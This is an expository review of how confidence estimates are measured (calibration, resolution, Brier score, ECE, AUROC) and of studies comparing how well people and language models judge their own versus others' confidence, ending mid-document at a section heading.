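# Judging Confidence in Oneself and in Others: Evidence from People and Language Models

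## What does it mean to judge how reliable a confidence estimate is?

A confidence estimate is a probability, or a phrase standing for one, that someone attaches to an answer to show how likely it is to be right. People give such estimates in quizzes, medical diagnoses and weather forecasts, and language models give them when users ask. Psychologists study people's estimates as part of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Researchers who work on language models have adopted many of the psychologists' measures, along with others from weather forecasting.

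Suppose someone is asked when the Suez Canal opened and replies, "1869, and I'm 90% sure." An assessor, who may be the speaker thinking again, a colleague or a second model, then has to judge how reliable the 90% is. Under the usual standard, given in *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025), an output of 90% confidence should have a 90% chance of being correct. The assessor needs a run of answers to tell whether the speaker meets this standard. The date 1869 is right, but 90% is still a bad estimate if the speaker gets only half of such answers right. If the date had been wrong, 90% could still have been a good estimate, since a speaker who is right nine times in ten is wrong the tenth time.

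### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

The simplest task is to rate how likely a single answer, such as 1869, is to be correct. The person who gave the answer can do this, and so can an observer who only reads it, even without knowing how sure that person was.

People can be overconfident about their individual answers yet underestimate their total score. In *Actor–Observer differences in realism in confidence and frequency judgments* (Allwood and Johansson, 2004), 104 Swedish students answered 80 two-option general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Average confidence was 70.5% and accuracy was 65.8%, so the students were overconfident by almost five points. At the end they estimated how many they had got right, and those estimates fell about six points below their real scores. Part of the difference between the two measures may come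 from the scale, because a rating of a single answer could not go below 50% while an estimated total could. In a second experiment, the answerers estimated their own totals at 48% on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The same people can therefore be overconfident on one task and not on the other. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish overestimating one's performance from being too certain about it. These are the same for a single two-option answer but can differ for a score, since a student can be far too certain of having done badly. A single overall estimate also cannot separate a general habit of rating oneself high or low from an inability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, as Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition*.

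The remaining task is to judge the stated confidence itself, such as whether 90% is too high, too low or about right. Psychologists call this a second-order judgment. In *Unskilled and unaware*, Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked 653 students to estimate their quiz score and then rate their confidence in that estimate on a five-point scale. The lowest-scoring quarter averaged 47 out of 100, but their estimates averaged 71. Within that quarter, students whose estimates were further off were slightly more confident in them, though miscalibration accounted for only about 6% of the variation in confidence. This may simply be because students in every quarter who gave higher estimates were also more confident in them, and among low scorers a higher estimate is usually less accurate.

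An assessor can reach a second-order judgment in two different ways. Someone who knows the canal's history might put the probability at 99% and conclude that the speaker's 90% was too low. An assessor who knows nothing about canals but has kept a record of the speaker's past answers can reply that the speaker is right 80% of the time when claiming 90% confidence, which requires no opinion about 1869. An assessor can therefore be good at rating answers but bad at rating confidence, or the reverse.

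### Calibration, resolution and the scores built from them

Every measure below needs two inputs for each answer: a stated confidence and a verdict of correct or incorrect.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at each confidence level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always says 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds the overall share of correct answers. It is a cruder measure than calibration because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Resolution is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the average confidence. Weather forecasters use "reliability" to mean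 only calibration, which is narrower than the everyday sense.

The Brier score combines calibration and resolution. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Now sort the $N$ answers into groups by stated confidence. Group $k$ holds $n_k$ answers, all with confidence $p_k$, of which a share $a_k$ is correct, and $a$ is the share correct overall. The score then splits exactly into three terms:

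$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{outcome variance}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

The split goes back to a 1973 paper by Murphy. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms by comparing three Brier scores. The first is the score of the stated confidences. The second is the score after each confidence is replaced with the share of answers in its group that were correct. The third is the score of a forecast that gives the overall share correct, $a$, for every answer. Calibration error is the first score minus the second, and resolution is the third minus the second. Outcome variance is the third score itself. It depends only on $a$, peaking at 0.25 when half the answers are correct and falling to zero when all or none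 are. Brier scores from question sets of different difficulty therefore cannot be compared directly.

Work on language models more often reports expected calibration error, or ECE. It uses plain gaps where the Brier term squares them, and it usually groups nearby confidences into bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert a_k - p_k\rvert$$

Here $p_k$ is the average confidence in the bin. ECE has no term for resolution, so a model can bring its ECE close to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the verbal confidence of several small models with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal states. With 15 bins, verbal confidence had a clearly lower ECE than the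 probe (0.037 against 0.050), but with 10 bins the two nearly tied, at 0.033 and 0.034.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one. Adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged. Fleming and Lau's imaginary quiz-taker, who rates every correct answer 90% and every error 80% and gets 60% of the answers right, would have an AUROC of 1 but be overconfident by an average of 26 percentage points.

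Task difficulty affects AUROC too. Fleming and Lau stress that the same person will seem to discriminate better on an easy task than on a hard one.

Any mistakes in grading the answers also carry over into all of these measures. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, ranked four models by how informative their confidence was. The automatic grader used in earlier versions of the study had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly when the correct answer was part of a longer sentence. With better grading, the model that had ranked first came third.

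### A worked example with one hundred answers

Someone answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The answerer gives a confidence of 0.9 on 50 of the questions and gets 40 of those right, then gives 0.7 on the other 50 and gets 20 right. An observer who knows roughly how hard the questions are overall, but knows nothing about any individual question, gives every answer a confidence of 0.6.

The answerer's calibration error is half of $(0.9-0.8)^2$ plus half of $(0.7-0.4)^2$, or 0.05. Resolution is half of $(0.8-0.6)^2$ plus half of $(0.4-0.6)^2$, or 0.04. Outcome variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so the Brier score is $0.24 - 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.25$. AUROC is computed over the $60 \times 40 = 2{,}400$ pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,200 pairs, and the two tie in 1,000. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is $1{,}700/2{,}400$, or about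 0.71.

| | Answerer as stated | Observer | Answerer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.4 |
| Overconfidence | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The observer is better calibrated than the answerer and has a slightly better Brier score, but the observer's ratings don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Someone with time to double-check 50 answers could use the answerer's confidence to choose the 0.7 group, which contains 30 of the 40 mistakes. With the observer's ratings, they could do no better than choosing 50 answers at random, which would catch 20 mistakes on average.

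The last column shows the result of changing the answerer's 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.4. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but the Brier score falls to 0.20, well below the observer's. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, state the general rule that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution. Correction requires a record of earlier answers and their outcomes, and it helps with new questions only if the answerer's habits stay the same. Under those conditions, an assessor who knows nothing about the subject can turn badly calibrated confidence into estimates that are better than the answerer's or the observer's raw numbers.

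Calibration still matters when people use confidence estimates to make decisions. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses two, and a pass earns nothing. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. Someone who trusted the answerer's estimates would submit all 100 answers and lose 20 points, while someone who trusted the observer's would submit none. Someone using the corrected estimates would submit only the 50 answers rated 0.8, gaining 40 points and losing 20, for a net gain of 20.

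The same tension appears in real data. Ghosh and colleagues tested small models from the Qwen2.5 family on 842 questions, 28% of which they answered correctly. They compared the models' verbal confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Verbal confidence had about half the ECE of agreement (0.037 against 0.070) and about half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064). It was well calibrated mainly because it stayed close to the overall success rate, much like the observer above. Here, though, agreement's higher resolution outweighed its worse calibration, so it had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Which signal has the better Brier score depends on the sizes of the two terms, so a report that gives only the total omits what an assessor most needs to know, which is how much calibration and resolution each contributed.

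### What differs between oneself and someone else

When an answerer and an observer rate the same answer, they can differ in at least four ways: whether they produced it, what they know about the subject, what they can see of the thinking behind it, and whose answer they think it is. Any of these can cause a gap between their ratings. A fair comparison changes one and holds the others constant, which is hard to do.

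An assessor's subject knowledge is the easiest confound to overlook. Xiao and colleagues trained two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen did better than Llama, even on Llama's own answers. But Qwen also scored higher on the underlying exam questions, 83.5% to Llama's 78.3%, and an assessor who knows the right answer hardly needs insight into anyone's confidence. When the researchers hid the answers and asked only whether a given model would get the question right, most of Qwen's advantage disappeared.

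When people expect the answerer to be the better judge, it is usually because the answerer has access to the thinking behind the answer. The answerer may know that 1869 was a guess, or that it came from a half-remembered documentary. An observer learns this only if the answerer shares it, which is why Allwood and Johansson showed some observers the answerer's arguments or confidence ratings. But producing an answer does not guarantee access to the thinking behind it. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* proposes that judging one's own decision may require the same computation as inferring how well another person has done, because the information that drove the decision can differ from the information available for judging it.

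Private information is also hard to detect from outside. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that the models they compared succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A signal that predicts one model's success will therefore usually predict another's, so one model can seem well informed about another without access to its internal workings. To address this, they tested on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

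*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) isolates the effect of an answer's apparent source on a model's confidence. The experiment kept the question and answer identical and changed only whether the answer appeared as the model's own or as the user's. Any rise in confidence when the answer appeared as the model's own is therefore ownership bias.

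The form of the question also has to stay fixed. In one of the earlier experiments on people that Allwood and Johansson review, answerers rated their confidence from 50% to 100% while observers used 0% to 100%, and the choice of range alone shifts measured overconfidence. Models are at least as sensitive to the form of the question. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, whether they would answer or pass under the scoring rule above, with one point for a correct answer and minus two for a wrong one. Most of the numbers were 90 or higher, but the models passed on more than a quarter of the questions they rated that high. Passing makes sense only if the model's chance of being right is below two thirds.

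## Are people better at rating confidence in another person's answers than in their own?

Organisations often have someone other than the decision maker review a decision before acting on it, partly because they expect an outsider to judge more impartially how likely it is to succeed. Since about 1990, psychologists have tested that expectation by having two people rate their confidence in the same answer. The actor gives the answer and rates it, while the observer only rates it. Observers' ratings were more accurate in some experiments and actors' in others, depending largely on the task.

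### Doctors, nurses and simulated patients

Harvey, Koehler and Ayton (1997), in *Judgments of Decision Effectiveness*, had 60 students work in pairs, with one playing a psychiatrist and the other a nurse. A computer program simulated patients, each with a monthly "happiness index", and the psychiatrist chose a drug and a dose to try to bring the index to between 29 and 31. Before the next month's index appeared, the psychiatrist and the nurse each privately entered the probability that the treatment would work. Every pair treated eight patients ten times each.

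The index was 50 times a quantity $Y$ that changed from month to month:

$$Y_{t+1} = A\,Y_t(1-Y_t) + e$$

Here $e$ is random noise and $A$ sets the patient's condition. Without treatment, a patient with $A$ between 1 and 3 settles into a steady mood, one with $A$ between 3 and 3.57 alternates between high and low, and one with a larger $A$ swings unpredictably. Lithium lowers $A$ and an antidepressant raises it, so each patient has a constant dose that works most of the time. The doctor and the nurse saw the same readings and could learn about the patient equally well.

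Doctors gave their treatments an average 62% chance of working, and nurses gave the same treatments 52%. Only 37% worked, so both groups were overconfident, especially the doctors. The nurses' calibration error was 0.080, compared with 0.133 for the doctors, because their estimates were lower overall. Resolution was practically the same for both, at about 0.055, so the nurses were no better at telling which treatments would fail. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.235 for the nurses and 0.288 for the doctors. Both would have done better by giving the doctor's overall success rate every time, which would have scored 0.211.

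In 1990, Harvey and Ayton reported an 11-point gap in confidence on the same task. This may not independently confirm the 1997 paper's result, since Harvey and colleagues presented parts of that paper at a conference in 1990.

The doctors' extra confidence could have come from being in control. Harvey and colleagues cite a simulation by Tyebjee in which people who set a marketing budget themselves thought they were more likely to meet the sales target than people who were given a budget. But the nurses may also have disagreed with some of the doctors' choices. To separate these explanations, Harvey and colleagues ran four more experiments, each with 30 new pairs, in which the nurse also proposed a treatment. Both students rated both proposals, but only the doctor's took effect. If control mattered, only the doctors should have been unusually confident in their own proposals, whereas if disagreement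 mattered, the nurses should have been too.

| Experiment | What the nurse did | Confidence in doctors' treatments (doctor, nurse) | Confidence in nurses' treatments (doctor, nurse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rated only | 62%, 52% | – |
| 2 | Proposed a treatment after the doctor | 60%, 58% | 53%, 65% |
| 3 | Proposed a treatment before the doctor | 69%, 67% | 59%, 72% |
| 4 | As in 2, with the title of consulting psychiatrist | 66%, 66% | 57%, 74% |
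| 5 | As in 2, and both saw how the nurse's treatment would have worked | 65%, 57% | 55%, 63% |

In the second experiment, the doctors' extra confidence in their own treatments almost disappeared, while the nurses were 12 points more confident than the doctors in the nurses' treatments. Neither having the nurse go first nor using the grander title changed this pattern. In the fifth experiment, where both students also learned how the nurse's treatment would have turned out, each group was 8 points more confident than the other in its own proposals. The nurses never had any control, so control can't explain this result.

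Disagreement alone doesn't explain why both sides rated the doctors' treatments almost equally in the three middle experiments. In the second and third, the doctors started out more confident in their own treatments, but the gap closed after the first couple of patients. Harvey and colleagues think the results closed it, since both students could see how the doctor's treatments had worked but not how the nurse's would have. In the fifth experiment, however, they saw results for both, and both gaps remained. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the doctors in the middle experiments kept suspecting that the nurse's untried idea was better, and that the results in the fifth experiment removed this doubt. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data and did not test it.

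Seeing results did not reduce the doctors' overconfidence. Across the three middle experiments, they overestimated their chances by 23 points on the first four patients and by 25 points on the last four.

### Naming countries reverses the result

Other research pointed the opposite way. In a 1990 study, Vallone and colleagues asked students to predict events in their own first year at university and in their roommates'. The students were at least as overconfident about their roommates as about themselves. In a 1994 paper, Koehler had participants answer open-ended questions, such as which film would win the Oscar for Best Picture. Observers were more confident in the answers than the participants who gave them were. On general-knowledge questions, the participants who answered were also better calibrated and had better resolution than the observers.

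Koehler and Harvey (1997), in *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, tried to find out why the two lines of research disagreed. In three similar tasks, two observers rated each actor's answers, one directly and the other after giving their own answer. The table compares the actors with the observers who rated directly.

| Task | Answers correct | Confidence (actor, observer) | Calibration error (actor, observer) | Resolution (actor, observer) |
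|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming countries | 32% | 38%, 50% | 0.051, 0.109 | 0.124, 0.089 |
| Dating events | 23% | 43%, 47% | 0.087, 0.125 | 0.026, 0.022 |
| Treating patients | 27% | 60%, 53% | 0.158, 0.146 | 0.031, 0.034 |

In the first task, 14 actors saw the outlines of 60 countries, without their neighbours, and tried to give each country's name, area, population, literacy rate and hemisphere. The actors were only slightly overconfident. The observers, who did not see the actors' ratings, expected half the answers to be right when fewer than a third were. Their resolution was also worse than the actors', and their ratings between 0% and 70% did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

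In the country-naming task, the actors had a large advantage, with a Brier score of 0.115 against 0.208 for the observers. The published figures imply that always giving the actor's overall success rate would have scored 0.188, so only the actors' ratings of individual answers improved on a constant guess at the right level. In the other two tasks, neither actors nor observers beat the corresponding constant guess.

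For the second task, actors guessed the years of 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Because few people would guess the exact year, the computer drew an interval around each guess. The interval extended ten years either way for a guess of 1920 and sixty years either way for a guess of 1520. Everyone then rated the chance that the true year fell inside the interval. Observers were only four points more confident than actors, which was not a statistically significant difference. Actors were still better calibrated than the two groups of observers combined, but resolution was low for everyone.

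Other participants in the dating task gave, instead of a probability, a range of years that they were 90% sure contained the right year. The actors' ranges contained it 37% of the time and the observers' 38%. The actors set slightly wider ranges, which again suggests lower confidence, but this difference was not significant either.

The third task again involved doctors and nurses, with 35 of each and another 35 nurses who proposed treatments. This time the nurse saw the doctor's choice together with the patient's latest reading, and so could not form an opinion while the doctor was deciding. Actors were again more confident than observers, by 7 points instead of 11, but the difference in calibration was very small and far from significant. The evidence that actors are more confident in their own treatments is therefore stronger than the evidence that observers are better calibrated.

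Koehler and Harvey noticed that the observers' average confidence stayed close to 50% in all three tasks, while the actors' ranged from 38% to 60%. The observers were substantially overconfident every time, and whether they looked better or worse than the actors depended mainly on how confident the actors were. The observers may have stayed near 50% partly because people with little to go on choose the middle of the scale, which is also where the cursor started in the dating task. This can't be the whole explanation, because nurses in the earlier experiments rated doctors' treatments as high as 67% on average.

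### Using the same scale and allowing a change of answer

In these experiments, observers had to rate the actor's answer even when they disagreed with it. In 1994, Allwood instead used questions with two options and let observers favour the one the actor had rejected. The same people were more accurate as observers than as actors, but also more confident and more overconfident. But they used a wider rating scale as observers, which by itself tends to raise measured overconfidence.

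Allwood and Johansson removed that difference by having both actors and observers rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. An observer who thought the actor was wrong circled the other option and rated their confidence in that. In the first experiment, 104 students answered questions as actors and then rated a partner's answers as observers. When observers saw only the partner's answers, their accuracy was 70.4%, almost five points higher than as actors. Their confidence rose by only about two points, to 72.7%, so overconfidence fell from 4.7 points to 2.4.

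Almost all of this improvement came from answers in the lowest confidence class, 50% to 59%. When Allwood and Johansson left out this class, the difference in overconfidence was no longer significant. The students' ratings in this class were about right when they were actors but too low when they were observers. A likely reason is that an observer with no idea of the answer keeps the actor's choice and rates it 50%, but the actor may have had some reason for choosing it, so it is right more than half the time.

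It did not recur in their second experiment either, in which 24 students answered 90 questions and a different 24 rated the answers. This time the observers were more overconfident than the actors (9.6 points versus 6.7), but the difference was not significant. The observers were again both more accurate and more confident.

The actors had slightly better resolution than the observers in the first experiment (0.038 against 0.035), and the difference remained when the lowest class was removed. In the second experiment, the actors' resolution was 0.023 and the observers' was 0.018, a difference just short of significance. However, the observers were more accurate, which lowered the maximum resolution they could reach, because resolution cannot exceed outcome variance and that variance shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Based on average accuracy in the first experiment, the maximum was roughly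 0.225 for the actors and 0.208 for the observers, and both groups reached about 17% of it. On the same rough measure, the actors were still ahead in the second experiment, with about 10% against 8%. The evidence that people are better at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones than observers are is therefore much weaker here than in the countries task.

When observers can change the answer, their confidence rating may not be about the actor's answer. An observer who thinks the actor's answer has a 30% chance of being right circles the other option and rates it 70%. Disagreement can therefore produce a high rating, whereas it lowers average confidence when the nurse must rate the doctor's treatment.

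The students in the first experiment were more overconfident about their own individual answers than about their partners', but more pessimistic about their own total scores. They underestimated their own totals by about six points and their partners' by only 2.8. The gap was much wider in the second experiment, where observers estimated the actors' score at 69.1%, which was 8 points too high, while the actors underestimated their own score by over 12 points.

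Allwood and Johansson suggest that people who find questions hard dwell on their own ignorance and forget that others find the questions hard too. They also mention a Scandinavian norm against showing off, which would limit how far the result applies outside Scandinavia.

### Two causes that work in opposite directions

Koehler and Harvey propose that two differences between actors and observers affect confidence at the same time. The first, which they call discrepant belief, arises because the actor chooses the answer. Suppose a doctor thinks that a 10 mg dose has a 60% chance of working and a 15 mg dose a 50% chance, while a nurse thinks the reverse. The doctor prescribes 10 mg and rates it 60%, but the nurse rates it 50%. If the nurse were choosing, the nurse would pick 15 mg and rate it 60%, and the doctor would rate it 50%. Neither is more confident in general. Each picks the option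 that their own knowledge supports best, and someone with different knowledge will on average find less support for it.

Lower ratings should usually improve the observer's calibration, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions. In experiments that Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite, answers that people gave with complete certainty were wrong about 20% of the time. Lower ratings should not improve resolution, because nothing gives the observer better knowledge than the actor has.

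The second difference, differential unpacking, concerns the alternatives that each person has in mind. An actor trying to name a country may think of Ecuador and Colombia before settling on Peru, and still remember them when rating Peru. An observer who simply reads "Peru" may compare it with a vague alternative, "some other country". Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler proposed in 1994, describes how this could affect a probability judgment. The judged probability of a hypothesis $H$ against its alternative $K$ depends on the support $s$ that a person finds for each:

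$$P(H,K) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H)+s(K)}$$

According to the theory, a possibility gains support when someone names it instead of leaving it inside a broader category. In an invented example, Peru and "some other country" each have a support of 4, so the observer gives Peru a 50% chance. The actor thinks of Ecuador, Colombia and the rest separately. If that raises the total support for the other countries to 7, the actor gives Peru 4 out of 11, or about 36%.

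Unpacking should reduce the actor's overconfidence and improve resolution. When the actor is wrong, the correct answer will often be one of the candidates the actor considered and rejected. A strong rejected candidate lowers confidence in just the cases where an error is more likely.

These two causes fit the main reversals well. A doctor and a nurse can both easily think of other doses, so discrepant belief should have the larger effect and make the actor more confident. To name a country, the actor must search memory, which the observer may not do, so unpacking should have the larger effect and make the observer more confident. As the two causes would predict, actors had better resolution in the countries task and in Koehler's general-knowledge questions, but not in the treatment task.

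Another of Koehler's 1994 experiments supports the same explanation. When he gave actors and observers the same fixed list of possible answers, so that observers no longer had to think of the alternatives themselves, the actors became more confident than the observers. Allwood and Johansson's observers were more confident than the actors even though they also had a fixed pair of answers. That is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because these observers could switch to the answer they preferred.

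Koehler and Harvey suggest that actors rating their confidence about dates stop thinking of the separate years they considered and judge only whether the event fell before, inside or after the interval. Actors would then see the alternatives much as observers do, which would explain the small difference in confidence. But the dating and country tasks differ in other ways, including subject matter and whether a rating covers one answer or a whole interval, so comparing them cannot show that this explanation is correct.

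More direct tests have given less support to the idea that rejected alternatives lower an actor's confidence. If they do, confidence should rise as the actor forgets them. In 1994, Koehler found that actors' confidence rose to about the observers' level after an unrelated task. Koehler and Harvey tried to repeat this effect by having actors name all 60 countries before rating their answers. These actors averaged 37% confidence, practically the same as the 38% among actors who rated each answer immediately. A similar delay made no difference with dates. Koehler and Harvey point out that naming more countries may have kept the alternatives in mind. That is plausible, but they still did not replicate the original effect.

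Asking observers for an alternative answer also failed to lower their confidence. If observers are overconfident because they don't think of alternatives, naming one should lower their ratings. Koriat and colleagues had already found that people judged their confidence somewhat better after listing reasons against their own answers, though two later studies that Allwood and Johansson cite did not reproduce that result. Observers who gave their own alternative averaged 52% confidence for countries, 48% for dates and 55% for treatments, compared with 50%, 47% and 53% for those who did not. All three averages were higher rather than lower, but none of the differences was significant.

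One possible reason is that observers in both groups were already trying to answer the questions themselves. But then they should have thought of alternatives without being asked, which makes it harder to explain why they were more confident than the actors.

Harvey and Ayton had also suggested that the nurses were better calibrated because someone who doesn't have to choose a treatment has more attention left for judging it. The fifth doctor-and-nurse experiment counts against this as the main explanation, because both students had to choose treatments and each still rated the other's treatments lower than the other did. Social motives are harder to rule out. Koehler and Harvey note that an actor may rate a factual answer low to avoid blame for a confident mistake, but rate a treatment high because recommending it seems to require confidence. None of the three tasks was set up to test this.

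### How a seen answer changes the observer's own guess

The dating task showed why asking for an alternative may not work. Observers in the second group saw the actor's year and then typed their own. Among participants who gave probabilities, the observers' guesses were off by 126 years on average, compared with 155 for the actors' guesses. The observers often knew enough to give a better answer than the actor's, but they were no less confident in the actor's.

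The actors' answers also seemed to influence the observers' own guesses. On average, an observer's guess was 82 years from the actor's, whereas guesses by different actors, who had not seen each other's answers, were 167 years apart. Participants who gave ranges instead of probabilities showed the same pattern, with distances of 87 and 184 years. An observer who reads "1840" and then thinks of 1850 may take the closeness of the two as support for 1840, even though they might have said 1750 if they hadn't seen it.

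Agreement is useful evidence when two people reach their answers independently. Observers who overlook how much the other person's answer influenced their own will give agreement too much weight. Koehler and Harvey suggested testing this by varying whether observers guess before or after seeing the other person's answer.

*Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006) ran that test with a similar list of 100 historical events. In the first experiment, 40 actors guessed the years. Of 80 observers, half made their own guesses before seeing an actor's, and half made them afterwards. Everyone then rated the chance that the true year lay within an interval around the actor's guess. By then, both groups of observers had seen the same information, and only the order differed.

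People who saw the actor's guess first gave it an average 53.1% chance of being right, compared with 48.1% among those who had made their own guess first. Only 18.5% of the intervals contained the right year, so both groups were overconfident, and those who saw the actor's guess first were more so. The median distance from the actor's guess was 10 years for guesses made after seeing it and 50 years for guesses made before.

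The actors' own confidence averaged 46.8%, about the same as that of observers who guessed first. Most of the other observers' extra confidence can therefore be explained by their having seen the answer too early. Discrepant belief should have made observers less confident than actors, but even those who guessed independently were not. For dates at least, the influence of the seen answer is better supported than either of Koehler and Harvey's two causes.

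Drawing attention to the influence did not remove it. In the second experiment, some observers who had seen the guess first also rated how much it had influenced them. They most often chose the maximum, 10 out of 10, yet their confidence was about the same as that of people who had not rated its influence. Overall, confidence was still higher when observers saw the answer first (54.3% compared with 50.9%).

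The third experiment tested whether people could deliberately disregard the actor's answer. One group of observers saw the answer first, then gave the year they would have guessed without it, followed by a final year that could take it into account. The second group guessed a year before seeing the actor's answer, then gave a final year. The median distance from the actor's answer was 20 years for the first group's supposedly independent guesses and 55 years for the second group's truly independent ones. Confidence in the actor's answer was 54.4% in the first group and 48.8% in the second.

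When Koehler and Beauregard adjusted statistically for the distance between the observer's guess and the actor's, the difference in confidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.3. This fits their explanation that observers mistake an influenced guess for an independent one, but doesn't prove it. The experiment did not vary distance on its own, and people who find an answer convincing for any reason will tend both to guess close to it and to rate it highly. Koehler and Beauregard also appear to have calculated their standard errors, which are around half a point, as if thousands of ratings were independent, when each group had only about 40 to 100 people. The statistical evidence is probably weaker than it looks, although the effect was in the same direction in all three experiments.

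People usually give too little weight to other people's guesses, even though averaging two guesses tends to reduce error. Koehler and Beauregard point out that being drawn towards someone else's answer could partly correct for this. Seeing the actor's answer may therefore improve an observer's own answer while making their confidence in the actor's answer less accurate.

The same influence might explain why the gap between doctors and nurses shrank from 11 points to 7. In the original setup the nurses could form an opinion while the doctor was still deciding, but in Koehler and Harvey's version they saw the decision immediately. These were separate experiments, though, and nobody appears to have directly tested whether this order matters for treatment decisions.

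### Letting the observer see more of the actor's thinking

Most observers in these experiments had only the actor's answer to judge from. For half of the questions in their first experiment, Allwood and Johansson also gave observers the actor's argument for the answer, the actor's confidence rating, or both. Some arguments were only a remark that the answer seemed logical. With the extra information, the observers' average confidence rose from 72.7% to 74.6%, and their resolution improved from 0.035 to 0.040, slightly above the actors' 0.038. Actors can therefore pass on some of what they know about how reliable an answer is.

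Resolution improved in the two groups that saw the actor's confidence ratings but not in the group that saw only arguments. The difference between groups was not statistically significant, so it's too early to conclude that confidence ratings are more useful than arguments.

Observers can also learn about a person's confidence by watching. In *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested women in pairs. One woman, the actor, decided which of two tones was higher and rated her confidence from 1 to 4. The other, the observer, tried to guess that rating without seeing it. In one condition the observer sat beside the actor and heard the same tones. In another she wore a soundproof headset and had to rely on what she could see, including how quickly the actor responded. The 48 participants in the analysis could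 judge another person's confidence about as accurately as their own.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, the observers estimated how sure the actor felt, whatever they themselves thought of the answer. The order of the conditions favoured observers, because everyone had practised the tone task alone for 250 trials, rating their own confidence, before watching someone else. The result is still relevant to what an observer can know, because someone who has heard the tones and seen the actor hesitate has far more information than someone reading a country's name on a form. Experiments that give the observer only the finished answer may therefore exaggerate actors' advantage in everyday situations.

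## Can people tell who is overconfident, themselves or others?

To decide how far to discount a colleague's "I'm 90% sure", a manager needs an opinion about the colleague, which isn't needed to rate the answer itself. People deciding whether to discount their own confidence need a similar opinion about themselves. When psychologists ask people how biased they and others are, people usually say that others are more biased. But when economists paid people to say whether others had overestimated their own quiz scores, most wrongly said no.

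### The bias blind spot

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for successes but blaming failures on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students may be less biased than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues had another 30 students compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, but these students still rated themselves as less biased, at 5.05 against 5.85. They could not all have been right, because the students in a class cannot, on average, be less biased than the class average.

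The result has held up well. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) ran new versions of the experiments with 969 people, both students in Hong Kong and online participants in the United States. They found a gap of about one standard deviation.

People also stand by their self-assessments after reading about the bias that may have shaped them. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. After reading that most people do this, the students had to say how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 thought it would be less favourable than their own ratings. Most of the others expected it to agree with them, and a few expected it to be more favourable. Some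 of the students must have judged their own ratings correctly, since plenty of people are better than average, but we can't tell from their answers which ones did.

In another experiment, pairs of students took a sham test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the good score rated the test as more valid. Students in these pairs then rated how much each person's score had influenced their opinion of the test, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. Most of this gap came from the students with good scores, who gave their partners an average of 5.00 and themselves 3.67. They may have been partly right that their partners were more influenced, since the students with bad scores had rated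 the test's validity at 2.13, far below the scale's midpoint of 4, while those with good scores had rated it at 4.53, only slightly above the midpoint.

### Where people look for bias

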